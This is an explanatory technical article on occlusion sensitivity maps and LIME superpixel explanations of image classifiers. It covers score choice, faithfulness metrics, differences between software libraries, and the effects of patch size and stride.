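# Occlusion sensitivity maps and LIME superpixel explanations of image classifiers

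## Explaining a classifier by covering parts of the image

An image classifier gives a picture a score for how strongly it matches each class on a fixed list, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a particular photograph was classified as a dog. Occlusion sensitivity and LIME partly explain a classification without using the weights. Both methods hide part of the picture, run the classifier again on the altered copy and record how much the score for the class changes.

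*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced occlusion sensitivity, which moves a grey square across a photograph and maps the probability of the correct class at each position. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which greys out random sets of superpixels (groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour) and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

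Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a scene or only used its surroundings. One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face with the grey square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

### Class scores: logits and probabilities

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one number per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A step called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ among $n$ classes, its probability is

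$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z_i}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. "Class score" means the number that an explanation tracks, either the logit or the probability. The choice between them can change the explanation of a picture.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for dog, 2 for ball and 1 for cat. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If covering the ball lowers its logit to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.94, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and that of "ball" has fallen. If covering a piece of background lowers all three logits by 1, an explanation based on the logit shows a loss for "dog", while one based on the probability shows no change. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove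 that adding the same amount to every logit never changes the probabilities.

A probability near 1 also barely changes when its logit does. Suppose the logits are 10 for "dog" and 0 for two other classes. If covering a region lowers the dog logit to 8, the probability of "dog" falls by less than 0.001, so a map of probabilities would be almost blank there. Lerma and Lucas, writing about methods that use gradients, generally prefer probabilities, partly because training compares probabilities with the right answers. They make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the output is close to its limit. Zeiler and Fergus mapped probabilities, and Ribeiro and colleagues also explained the probability of a class.

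Each class has its own score and therefore its own explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain three classes separately for one photograph. Google's Inception network had given the photograph probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, so "electric guitar" was wrong, but the explanation for that class highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable.

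### Attribution maps and black-box access

Occlusion sensitivity produces an attribution map, a picture in which each pixel or region has a number for its influence on the class score. LIME's weights also form an attribution map, with one number per superpixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as dividing credit or blame for a single prediction among the input's features. Regions that raised the score have positive numbers, and regions that lowered it have negative ones. The map concerns one classifier, one image and one class, so it is not evidence of how the classifier treats a class, such as dogs, in general.

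Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, since causal claims need assumptions about how the data arose, and few studies state them. Covering part of a picture does intervene on the classifier's input, so the cover causes the change in the class score. But the cover both removes the dog's face and adds a grey square, and the change in score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

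Both methods need only black-box access, meaning that the user can submit images and read the outputs. White-box methods, by contrast, use the inside of the network. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) put the occlusion method in a class they call input modification. They separate it from methods that work backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate each pixel's contribution. Many of those methods use gradients, the rates at which the class score changes when a pixel or an internal value changes slightly.

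A method that needs only black-box access can explain many different classifiers, including, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, ones that nobody has built yet. Lerma and Lucas show that two networks can return identical probabilities and still have very different logit gradients, so their gradient maps differ. A method that uses only the probabilities gives both networks the same map if the settings and random draws are the same. However, it takes more computing time because it has to run the classifier again for every altered copy of the image.

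### Three choices that define a removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods as ways of simulating the removal of features and measuring the effect on the model. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one respect and attributes the difference in outcome to that respect. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter version of the same work, specifies each method by how it removes a feature, which output it studies and how it summarises the effects.

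Removal is harder than it sounds, because a classifier that expects a full grid of pixels will not accept an image with a hole in it. Something has to go into the gap, and that something is the fill. If $S$ is the set of regions left visible, $x_S$ their pixels and $r$ the fill for all the others, the classifier $f$ receives a perturbed image and returns

$$u(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}})$$

where $\bar{S}$ stands for the hidden regions and $f$ gives the class score. Covert and colleagues list the fill of occlusion as zeros, although Zeiler and Fergus describe a grey square. The two descriptions are closer than they look: Zeiler and Fergus's network subtracts the average training image from its input, so a zero there stands for an average pixel and not a black one. For LIME on images the fill is a default value that the user sets, such as grey. Covert and colleagues do not count a blur as full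 removal, because a blurred mountain is still visibly a mountain.

Both methods explain the classifier's score for one class on one image. Other methods in the framework track the classifier's error instead, which requires knowing the correct label.

The summary is where occlusion and LIME part ways. Occlusion hides one region at a time. With $D$ for the set of all regions, the credit of region $i$ is the score of the whole image minus the score without that region:

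$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

LIME hides many regions at once, in many combinations, and looks for numbers $b_i$ that make a simple sum come close to the classifier's scores:

$$u(S) \approx b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i$$

The number $b_i$ is the credit of superpixel $i$. The sum is the surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the classifier near one image.

The summaries can disagree even when a picture has only two relevant regions. Suppose the class score is either 1 or 0, and we fit the sum to all four possible perturbed images with equal weight. LIME differs from this example in that it weights the images unequally and usually keeps only some of the superpixels.

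| How the classifier behaves | Both visible | Only left | Only right | Neither | Credit from hiding one at a time | Credit from the fitted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either region is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| The classifier needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

An image of two dogs side by side is an example of the top row. If one dog is covered, the classifier still labels the image "dog" because the other is visible. Hiding one region at a time therefore gives both dogs a credit of zero, even though they are the reason for the label. In the bottom row, each region receives full credit, so the credits add up to 2 for a score of 1. The fitted sum avoids both problems, but it gives the same credits in both rows, even though the classifier needs only one region in the top row and both in the bottom row. Only the constant $b_0$ differs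 (¼ in the top row, −¼ in the bottom row), and a map of the regions doesn't show it.

The summaries also differ in how many classifier runs they need. Hiding each of $d$ regions once takes $d$ runs, plus one for the whole image. Trying every combination takes $2^d$ runs, which for 50 superpixels is more than a million billion, so LIME uses a random sample of the combinations.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

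An explanation can be good in two largely unrelated ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. These definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, but they also apply to image classifiers.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique, and did well on a public set of test photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, text in a lower corner saying where the photograph came from. The researchers computed a heat map from inside the model, and it put most of the weight on the tag. To check this, they edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse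 pictures made the "horse" decision much weaker, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the output of a neural network trained for the same task.

For the Fisher vector classifier, a map that highlighted the horse would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the scrap of text in the corner, even though this would look like a mistake to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to scoring a map by its overlap with a hand-drawn box around the horse.

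Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. Ribeiro and colleagues had already asked only that an explanation match the classifier's behaviour close to the image being explained, accepting that it might fail elsewhere.

### Deletion and insertion scores

A heat map can be put to the test without human judges, because it implies a prediction: take away the regions with the highest numbers and the class score should collapse. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this into two widely used measures. (RISE itself is a relative of LIME. It hides random parts of the image and gives each pixel the average class score of the copies in which that pixel stayed visible.)

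To compute the deletion score, the tester starts from the original image, removes a fixed number of pixels at a time in order of claimed importance, most important first, and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. For the insertion score, the tester starts from an image without the content and restores the pixels in the same order until the picture is complete, so a high score is good.

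Suppose an image has four regions of equal size, and a map ranks them A, B, C, D from most to least important. The tester removes them in that order, then starts again from an empty image and restores them in the same order. For simplicity, both tests use the same fill.

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability during deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
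| Probability during insertion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each step changes a quarter of the image. With straight lines between the points, the area under each curve is a quarter of the sum of the three middle values and half of each end value. For deletion that gives 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.30. For insertion it gives 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.45) = 0.675. A map with the ranking reversed, D, C, B, A, would have a deletion score of 0.675 and an insertion score of 0.30, both worse. The scores depend only on the ranking, so these tests don't check the sizes of the numbers in the map. A map that gave A a hundred times the credit of B would get the same scores as one that put A just ahead.

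The deletion and insertion scores both lie between 0 and 1. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which makes their scores hard to compare with those from full runs. Both tests also need something to fill in the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier might mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon.

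The two measures also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion gives better scores to maps that spread their credit widely, while deletion gives better scores to sharper ones. The paper considers deletion the better test because it starts from the real image and tests the classifier on pictures close to it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary picture far from the real image, which was black in that study's experiments.

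## How a sliding patch produces an occlusion sensitivity map

To make an occlusion map, the user chooses the class, the size of the patch (the square that covers part of the image), the patch's fill, and the stride, which is the number of pixels the patch moves between measurements.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the class score.
2. Place the patch in the top left corner, so that the fill replaces the pixels under it.
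3. Run the classifier on this perturbed image, subtract the new score from the original score and store the difference.
4. Restore the hidden pixels, move the patch to the right by one stride and measure again. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge and move down by one stride.
5. After the last position, combine the stored differences into a map.

If $x$ is the original image, $x^{(p)}$ the same image with the patch at position $p$, and $f$ the class score, the stored difference is

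$$\Delta_p = f(x) - f(x^{(p)})$$

A positive difference means the content under the patch supported the class. A negative difference means the score rose, which can happen when the patch hides evidence for a competing class or the fill looks like the class. A difference near zero means either that the classifier does not use the region or that something elsewhere in the image makes up for its loss, as with the two dogs side by side.

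If the stride is smaller than the patch, neighbouring positions overlap and most pixels have several differences. Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework, gives each pixel the average. With $P_j$ for the set of positions at which the patch covers pixel $j$, the value of the map at that pixel is

$$M_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|} \sum_{p \in P_j} \Delta_p$$

For example, an image might be a single strip of five cells with a class score of 0.90. A patch two cells wide with a stride of one cell then has four positions.

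| Cells under the patch | Class score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The averages for the five cells are 0.00, 0.20, 0.45, 0.225 and −0.05. Cell 3 correctly has the highest value, because the score fell only when the patch hid it. Hiding cells 1 and 2 together changed nothing, but cell 2 still gets 0.20 because another patch hid it along with cell 3. Averaging therefore raises the values of cells next to an important region. Another weakness is that the value of each end cell depends on a single measurement.

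Some software doesn't average. Zeiler and Fergus plotted one value for each position of the grey square. MATLAB's *occlusionSensitivity* function also computes one value per position, and can then enlarge this small grid to the size of the image by interpolation. Interpolation makes the map look smooth but adds no measurements, so a map enlarged from a 7 × 7 grid still contains only 49 measurements.

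Occlusion tools need a rule for the edges of the image, where the patch may not fit. Captum starts with the whole patch inside the top left corner and clips the last patch in a row if it would extend past the edge. On an image 224 pixels wide, with a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 10, the last patch starts 200 pixels from the left edge and covers only 24 columns. The MathWorks function can either centre the first patch on the corner of the image, so that about three quarters of it lies outside, or use only full-size patches and skip any that would cross the boundary. With clipped patches, a low value near the edge may only mean that the patch hid less of the image there.

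### Recording the logit, the probability or the most likely label

The earlier photograph, with logits of 4 for dog, 2 for ball and 1 for cat, shows how the choice of output changes a whole map. In this example, the patch has four positions with the following effects.

| Covered region | Change in the logits | Fall in the dog logit | Fall in the dog probability | Most likely label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
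| Ball | Ball falls by 2 | 0 | −0.09 | Dog |
| Dog's ear | Dog falls by 1 | 1 | 0.18 | Dog |
| Dog's face | Dog falls by 3 | 3 | 0.63 | Ball |
| Grass | All three fall by 1 | 1 | 0 | Dog |

The ear and the grass look equally important on a map of logits, but on a map of probabilities the grass disappears and the ball becomes negative. The logit map is useful for seeing how much evidence for "dog" a region contributes, and the probability map for seeing how the region affects "dog" relative to the other classes.

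A map of the most likely label marks only the dog's face. It leaves out any fall in the score that is too small to put another class ahead. A drop from 0.95 to 0.55 does not appear, while a drop from 0.40 to 0.38 does if a rival class has 0.39. But the map shows which class takes over, which a map of a single class cannot do. Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, calls the two maps the "correct class heatmap" and the "most-likely class image". He also points out that the colour at a location shows the result of hiding that location. If a dog's face has the colour for "tennis ball", the classifier chose "tennis ball" when the face was hidden, not because it mistook the face for a ball.

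### How many classifier runs a map needs

For a square image of width $W$, a patch of width $k$ and a stride of $s$, the Captum code places the patch at

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{W - k}{s} \right\rceil + 1$$

positions along each side, where the brackets mean rounding up. The whole map takes $n^2$ runs, plus one for the original image. Many classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels. With a 32-pixel patch, the counts are as follows.

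| Stride | Positions along each side | Runs with the patch | Patches over a pixel in the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 7 | 49 | 1 |
| 8 | 25 | 625 | 16 |
| 1 | 193 | 37,249 | 1,024 |

On a computer that classifies 100 images a second, the first map would take half a second, the second about six seconds and the third a little over six minutes. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs. The increase is steeper for three-dimensional images such as medical scans, where the patch is a cube. A scan 224 voxels wide in every direction needs 15,625 runs at a stride of 8. The runs are independent, so the computer can process many perturbed images in one batch, which saves time but uses more memory.

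The stride also determines how evenly the patches cover the image. *SlidingWindow*, in the explanation library XAITK, defaults to a patch of 50 × 50 pixels and a stride of 20. Since 20 does not divide 50, some pixels lie under two patch positions along each axis and others under three, so between four and nine patches cover each pixel away from the edges. A program that added up the differences without dividing by the number of patches over each pixel would produce a regular pattern of stripes unrelated to the picture.

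### Zeiler and Fergus's three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus tried the method on an eight-layer neural network they had trained on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes. They moved the grey square across three test photographs and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class, the most likely label and the activity of one feature map in the fifth layer. A feature map is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. For each photograph, they chose the map that responded most strongly when nothing was covered.

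In the photograph of the Pomeranian, that feature map responded to the dog's face, so covering the face lowered both the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian". The two measurements disagreed in the other two photographs. In the second, which showed a car with text on it, the strongest feature map responded to the text, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. In the third, which showed an Afghan hound among people, the strongest feature map responded to faces, but the probability fell when the square covered the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the most active one need not determine the label.

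The version that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014 gives the correct label of the second photograph as "car wheel". This makes the result less surprising, because any classifier that recognises car wheels should be less confident when the wheel is covered. The example still shows that feature maps can mislead, since someone who looked only at the strongest one would have concluded that the network relied on the text.

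The same version lists the labels that ranked first for at least one patch position in each picture. For the car they were "car wheel", "racer", "cab" and "police van". For the Pomeranian they were the correct breed, "tennis ball" and two other breeds, keeshond and Pekinese. The Afghan hound photograph produced ten labels, including "mortarboard", "academic gown", "neck brace" and "ice lolly". Thoma considers the confusion with "ice lolly" a sign that the picture needs further investigation. The colour scales of the three probability maps go up to about 0.7, 0.9 and 0.25, so in one photograph the probability of the correct class never rose above about a quarter. When no class is far ahead, a small change in the scores can change the label.

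Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates objects in the scene and doesn't rely only on the surroundings. The maps are reasonable evidence of this for these three photographs, because in each one the same grey square lowered the probability much more over the object than over most of the background. The mere presence of a grey square is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop, although the square itself may still have a larger effect in some places than in others.

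Three photographs can't show how often the network behaves this way. Zeiler and Fergus do not explain how they chose them or report a count over a larger sample. The network's first choice was wrong for 38.4% of the validation photographs, and three examples are weak evidence of what it relied on in those. A classifier can also use the object for one class and a shortcut for another, like the Fisher vector classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. A stronger test would take a random sample of photographs from many classes and count how often hiding the object lowers the score more than hiding an equal area of background.

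Neither the 2013 preprint nor the 2014 version gives the size of the grey square, its stride or its exact shade. Readers therefore cannot reproduce the three maps exactly from the text. They also cannot tell how much the maps' appearance depends on the size of the square, which strongly affects maps of this kind.

### The experiment with five dogs

The 2013 preprint includes a second experiment with covered images, which the 2014 version leaves out. In it, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the network treats the same part of the face, such as the left eye, as the same thing in different photographs, although it has no built-in mechanism for matching parts. The experiment doesn't produce a map or use the class score.

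They drew five photographs of dogs at random from those that showed the dog from the front. In each one they covered the left eye and recorded how the numbers inside the network changed. They did the same for the right eye, the nose and random parts of the dog. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers that a layer produces for photograph $i$, and $\tilde{h}_i$ the list after covering, the change is

$$\epsilon_i = h_i - \tilde{h}_i$$

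They kept only the sign of each change and compared the signs between every two photographs. The measure of inconsistency is

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}(\operatorname{sign}(\epsilon_i), \operatorname{sign}(\epsilon_j))$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two lists differ. If covering the left eye changes three numbers by +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 in one photograph and by +0.1, −0.3 and −0.2 in another, the signs differ in one place out of three. A low value means that hiding the part has a similar effect on every dog. The results are averages, apparently of the share of signs that differ.

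| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the values for both eyes are clearly lower than for random parts. The result for the nose is less clear because its range (0.062 to 0.096) overlaps with that of the random parts (0.090 to 0.124). In layer 7, the differences almost disappear. Zeiler and Fergus take the layer 5 result as evidence that the network matches parts of the face to some degree, and suggest that the higher layers may be distinguishing breeds.

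Five dogs give only ten pairs, and the experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation based on where the parts lie in the image. Layer 5 still has a grid of values that correspond to positions in the image. In photographs taken from the front, the left eye tends to be in about the same place, so covering it changes about the same part of the grid each time. Random parts may lie in different places, and covering them would then change different parts of the grid even if the network did not represent eyes at all. Layer 7 has no such grid, so this explanation would also account for the missing difference there. Covering the same random location in all five photographs would have separated the two explanations.

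### What different software calls occlusion

Software libraries differ in what they compute as an occlusion map. *Occlusion sensitivity*, in the documentation of the Python library Xplique, defines the map as the original image's logit minus the covered image's logit. However, Xplique's code uses whatever the model outputs, so if the model ends with a softmax, the map is computed from probabilities. Captum also uses the model's output. For classification, MathWorks tells users to choose the softmax output, which gives probabilities.

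MONAI, a library for medical images, skips the subtraction. Its map contains the score of the covered image itself, so low values mark the important regions. Suppose the original probability is 0.9 and covering a tumour lowers it to 0.3. MathWorks' function gives the tumour 0.6 and an irrelevant region 0, while MONAI gives the tumour 0.3 and the irrelevant region 0.9. On the same colour scale, the two maps look like negatives of each other. Subtracting MONAI's values from the original score converts its map to MathWorks' form. Confusingly, the library's own description refers to "more negative" values as important, although a probability can't be negative. The short script in *Perform occlusion sensitivity with Tensorflow 2.0* (RaphaelMeudec, 2019) also stores the score of the covered image.

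The default settings vary just as much. The table includes a version of MONAI from before 1.0 because the procedure has changed even within that library.

| Software | Value in the map | Default patch | Default stride | Default fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xplique | Original minus covered score | 3 pixels | 3 pixels | 0 |
| Captum | Original minus covered score, averaged where patches overlap | None, the user must choose | 1 pixel | 0 |
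| MathWorks | Original minus covered score | 20% of the image size | 10% of the image size | Mean colour of the image |
| MONAI, current | Covered score, with a weighted average where patches overlap | 16 pixels | 12 pixels (an overlap of a quarter) | Fades to 0 in the middle of the patch |
| MONAI, older | Covered score | 15 pixels | 1 pixel | Mean value of the image |

On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, MATLAB's default patch is 45 pixels wide and Xplique's is 3, so MATLAB's covers 225 times the area. With default settings, Xplique runs the classifier about 5,500 times and the current version of MONAI about 360 times. An older version of MONAI centred the patch on every pixel and covered the red, green and blue values separately, so it needed 150,528 runs for one colour photograph. Xplique's documentation warns that small patch settings on a large image can make the number of perturbed images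 enormous, and that very large ones may make the map inaccurate.

The current version of MONAI also uses a soft patch by default. It multiplies the pixels in the middle by zero and changes the rest gradually less towards the edge, where they are almost unchanged. Where patches overlap, a pixel's score gives more weight to the measurements in which that pixel was near the middle of the patch. The soft edge avoids the sharp outline of a grey square, but a 16-pixel patch therefore hides less than 16 × 16 pixels of content.

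MONAI's default way of turning logits into scores also depends on the number of channels in the input image, which is hard to notice without reading the code. It uses softmax for images with several channels and a sigmoid for images with one, such as greyscale scans. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each logit separately, so the class scores need not add up to 1, and hiding evidence for one class doesn't raise the score of another. The example in the library's documentation, a three-class classifier of one-channel images, therefore uses the sigmoid. Its map behaves more like a map of logits than one of probabilities, although the values are labelled probabilities in the documentation. Users who want softmax scores for a greyscale scan can supply their own conversion function.

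## What patch size and stride do to the map

In an occlusion map, a small patch locates features well but may hide too little evidence to change the class score, while a large patch hides enough but doesn't show where in the covered area the evidence was. The stride only sets how densely the program samples the image, and therefore how often it runs the classifier.

### How the patch blurs a small feature

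Suppose the class score depends on a single pixel and falls by 0.6 whenever the patch hides that pixel. The patch is $w$ pixels wide and moves one pixel at a time. Along one axis, $w$ positions of the patch cover any given pixel away from the edges. If that pixel is $k$ pixels from the important one, $w-k$ of those positions also cover the important pixel. A program that averages over all the patches covering a pixel, as Captum does, therefore gives it the value

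$$M(k) = \frac{w-k}{w}\,\Delta \quad \text{for } k < w$$

where $\Delta$ is the full drop. From a distance of $w$ pixels onwards, the value is zero.

Other programs store each drop at the centre of the patch. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made their occlusion maps this way, so the value at a pixel is the change in score when the patch hides the area around it. The important pixel then becomes a flat square of width $w$, because every patch centred within half a patch width of it hides it. With a patch three pixels wide, the two rules give these values:

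| Distance from the important pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patches that cover this pixel | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Those that also cover the important pixel | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value if the program averages | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value if it stores the drop at the centre | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In two dimensions, the fractions for the two axes multiply. Averaging turns the important pixel into a pyramid of 5 × 5 pixels, with a ninth of the full drop at each corner, and the other rule turns it into a flat square of 3 × 3. With a 32-pixel patch, the pyramid is 63 pixels wide and the square 32, though the pyramid still peaks at the important pixel. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) averages over a 5 × 5 window with a stride of 1, so a single important pixel would leave a spot nine pixels wide on its maps.

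*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) describes a third rule, which adds each drop to every pixel under the patch and then divides the finished map by its total. This gives the same pyramid as averaging except near the edges, where values are lower because fewer patches cover those pixels.

The blur also merges neighbouring features. Suppose two important pixels have one irrelevant pixel between them. Hiding either important pixel lowers the score by 0.6, and hiding both lowers it by 1.2. With a three-pixel patch, averaging gives all three pixels 0.8. Storing each drop at the patch's centre gives the important pixels 0.6 each and the irrelevant one 1.2, so the brightest point on the map is a pixel that the classifier doesn't use. On an averaged map, a dip appears between two such features only if they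 are more than a patch width apart.

Most features are larger than one pixel, and the size of a bright area is a poor guide to the size of the feature. For example, an eye 11 pixels wide can produce bright areas of different widths with a 35-pixel patch, when the map records each drop in score at the patch's centre. The bright area is 45 pixels wide if the score falls as soon as the patch touches the eye, but 25 pixels wide if it falls only when the patch hides the whole eye.

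### What a smaller stride can and cannot add

A stride as large as the patch divides the image into separate tiles, and a feature on the border between two tiles is never completely hidden. For some patch to hide the whole of a feature $m$ pixels wide, wherever it lies along an axis, the stride $s$ must satisfy

$$s \le w - m + 1$$

With a 32-pixel patch and a feature 10 pixels wide, any stride up to 23 pixels is small enough for at least one patch to cover the whole feature. At a stride of 32, a 10 × 10 feature lies across a border between patches in about 48% of its possible positions. The map may then show two or four weak tiles, or nothing at all if part of the feature is enough for the classifier.

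A smaller stride also places the blurred spot more accurately, but it can't make the spot smaller than the patch allows. The examples above already use a stride of 1, the smallest possible, and neighbouring features still merge. Subtracting neighbouring measurements could recover some finer detail if every pixel contributed a fixed amount to the score, but image classifiers don't generally work that way. The subtraction would also amplify any noise in the measurements.

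### When two features can stand in for each other

When the two dogs are side by side, a small patch produces a blank map because it never covers both at once.

For a simple version, take a long strip of cells with two important ones four cells apart. The class score falls by 0.6 only if the patch hides both. With a stride of 1 and averaging, the map has these values:

| Patch width | Positions that hide both | Value at each important cell | Value halfway between them | Value one cell outside the pair |
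| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

A patch wide enough to cover both features produces bright cells on the map, but the irrelevant cells between the features get the same value as the features. An even wider patch raises the values and spreads the bright area further outwards without separating the features. The map can be more misleading if the program stores each drop at the centre of the patch. With a patch five cells wide, the only bright cell is then the one halfway between the features, which in the photograph could be the grass between the dogs.

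The patch needed to cover both features can also be impractically large. If the features are 120 pixels apart on an image 224 pixels wide, a square patch must be at least 121 pixels wide, which covers 29% of the image's area. Hiding that much may lower the score for reasons unrelated to the dogs.

Sarpong and Commey point out that occlusion tests a patch only with the rest of the image present. To test whether two regions can replace each other, one can cover both with separate small patches in the same perturbed image, much as LIME hides several superpixels at once.

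### How researchers choose the patch size

Selvaraju and colleagues compared occlusion maps with their own method, Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from gradients inside the network. For the occlusion maps, they tried square patches of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on the class "tiger cat" and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance. On an image 224 pixels wide, a single decisive pixel would appear as a square about 4% as wide as the image with the smallest patch and 40% with the largest.

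The researchers made this early judgement by eye, illustrated it with maps for one class, and did not measure which patch size was most faithful to the network. A smooth map is easier to read, but a wide patch makes any map smoother, whatever the classifier uses. Patch size can also affect comparisons with other methods. Selvaraju and colleagues treated occlusion maps as a faithful reference and reported an average rank correlation of 0.254 between them and Grad-CAM over 2,510 images. A different patch size would change the occlusion maps and could therefore change that correlation.

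MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* describes a similar compromise, in which a smaller patch shows smaller details but can make the map noisier. In its example, a network classified a photograph of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel, as "miniature poodle" with a probability of only 23%. To compare the three leading classes in more detail, the example used a 15-pixel patch and a stride of 10. The finer maps linked the dog's back to two poodle classes, and its mouth and ears to "Tibetan terrier". This suggested that the network would mistake close-ups of Laika's face for a Tibetan terrier, and it did so on a second photograph. The small patch led to a useful prediction here, but one example is little evidence of how often it would do so.

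*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review by Innani, You and colleagues, discusses patch size for microscope images of tissue. Large patches may remove several features at once, so the map can't show which one mattered. For example, one patch might hide both a gland and the immune cells next to it. Small patches can amplify noise and make the estimates unstable. The review recommends testing several sizes to see whether the result is stable, but it does not measure the effect of size.

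Part of the noise from small patches may come from their edges. A 10×10-pixel patch hides 100 pixels and has a perimeter of about 40, while a 90×90-pixel patch hides 8,100 and has a perimeter of about 360, so the small patch has nine times as much edge relative to its area. If the classifier reacts to the sharp edge as well as to the missing content, the edge can account for a larger part of the measured change when the patch is small.

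Studies that vary the patch size on images and measure the result appear to be rare, and none from 2025 or 2026 was found. Two 2026 studies of one-dimensional signals explain their choice of window size but do not compare alternatives. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses windows of 50 time points with a stride of 25 on recordings of brain activity. It presents this as a compromise between locating activity precisely and hiding enough of a pattern that extends over time.

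*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses a window of 64 samples because that covers exactly one cycle of its electrical waveforms. A shorter window would leave part of a repeating disturbance's cycle in place and distort the measurement. Photographs have no comparable natural unit, because the same object can fill the picture or occupy a few pixels.

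### Using several sizes or adapting the patch

The simplest remedy is to make several maps with different patch sizes. With a stride of 8 on a 224-pixel image, patches of 16, 32 and 64 pixels need 1,795 runs in total, plus one for the original image. A region that stands out at every size is less likely to be an accident of one setting. If a region stands out only under the largest patch, its features may be able to replace each other, or the patch may have removed too much. The maps are easier to interpret side by side than added together, because large patches usually cause larger drops and would dominate the sum.

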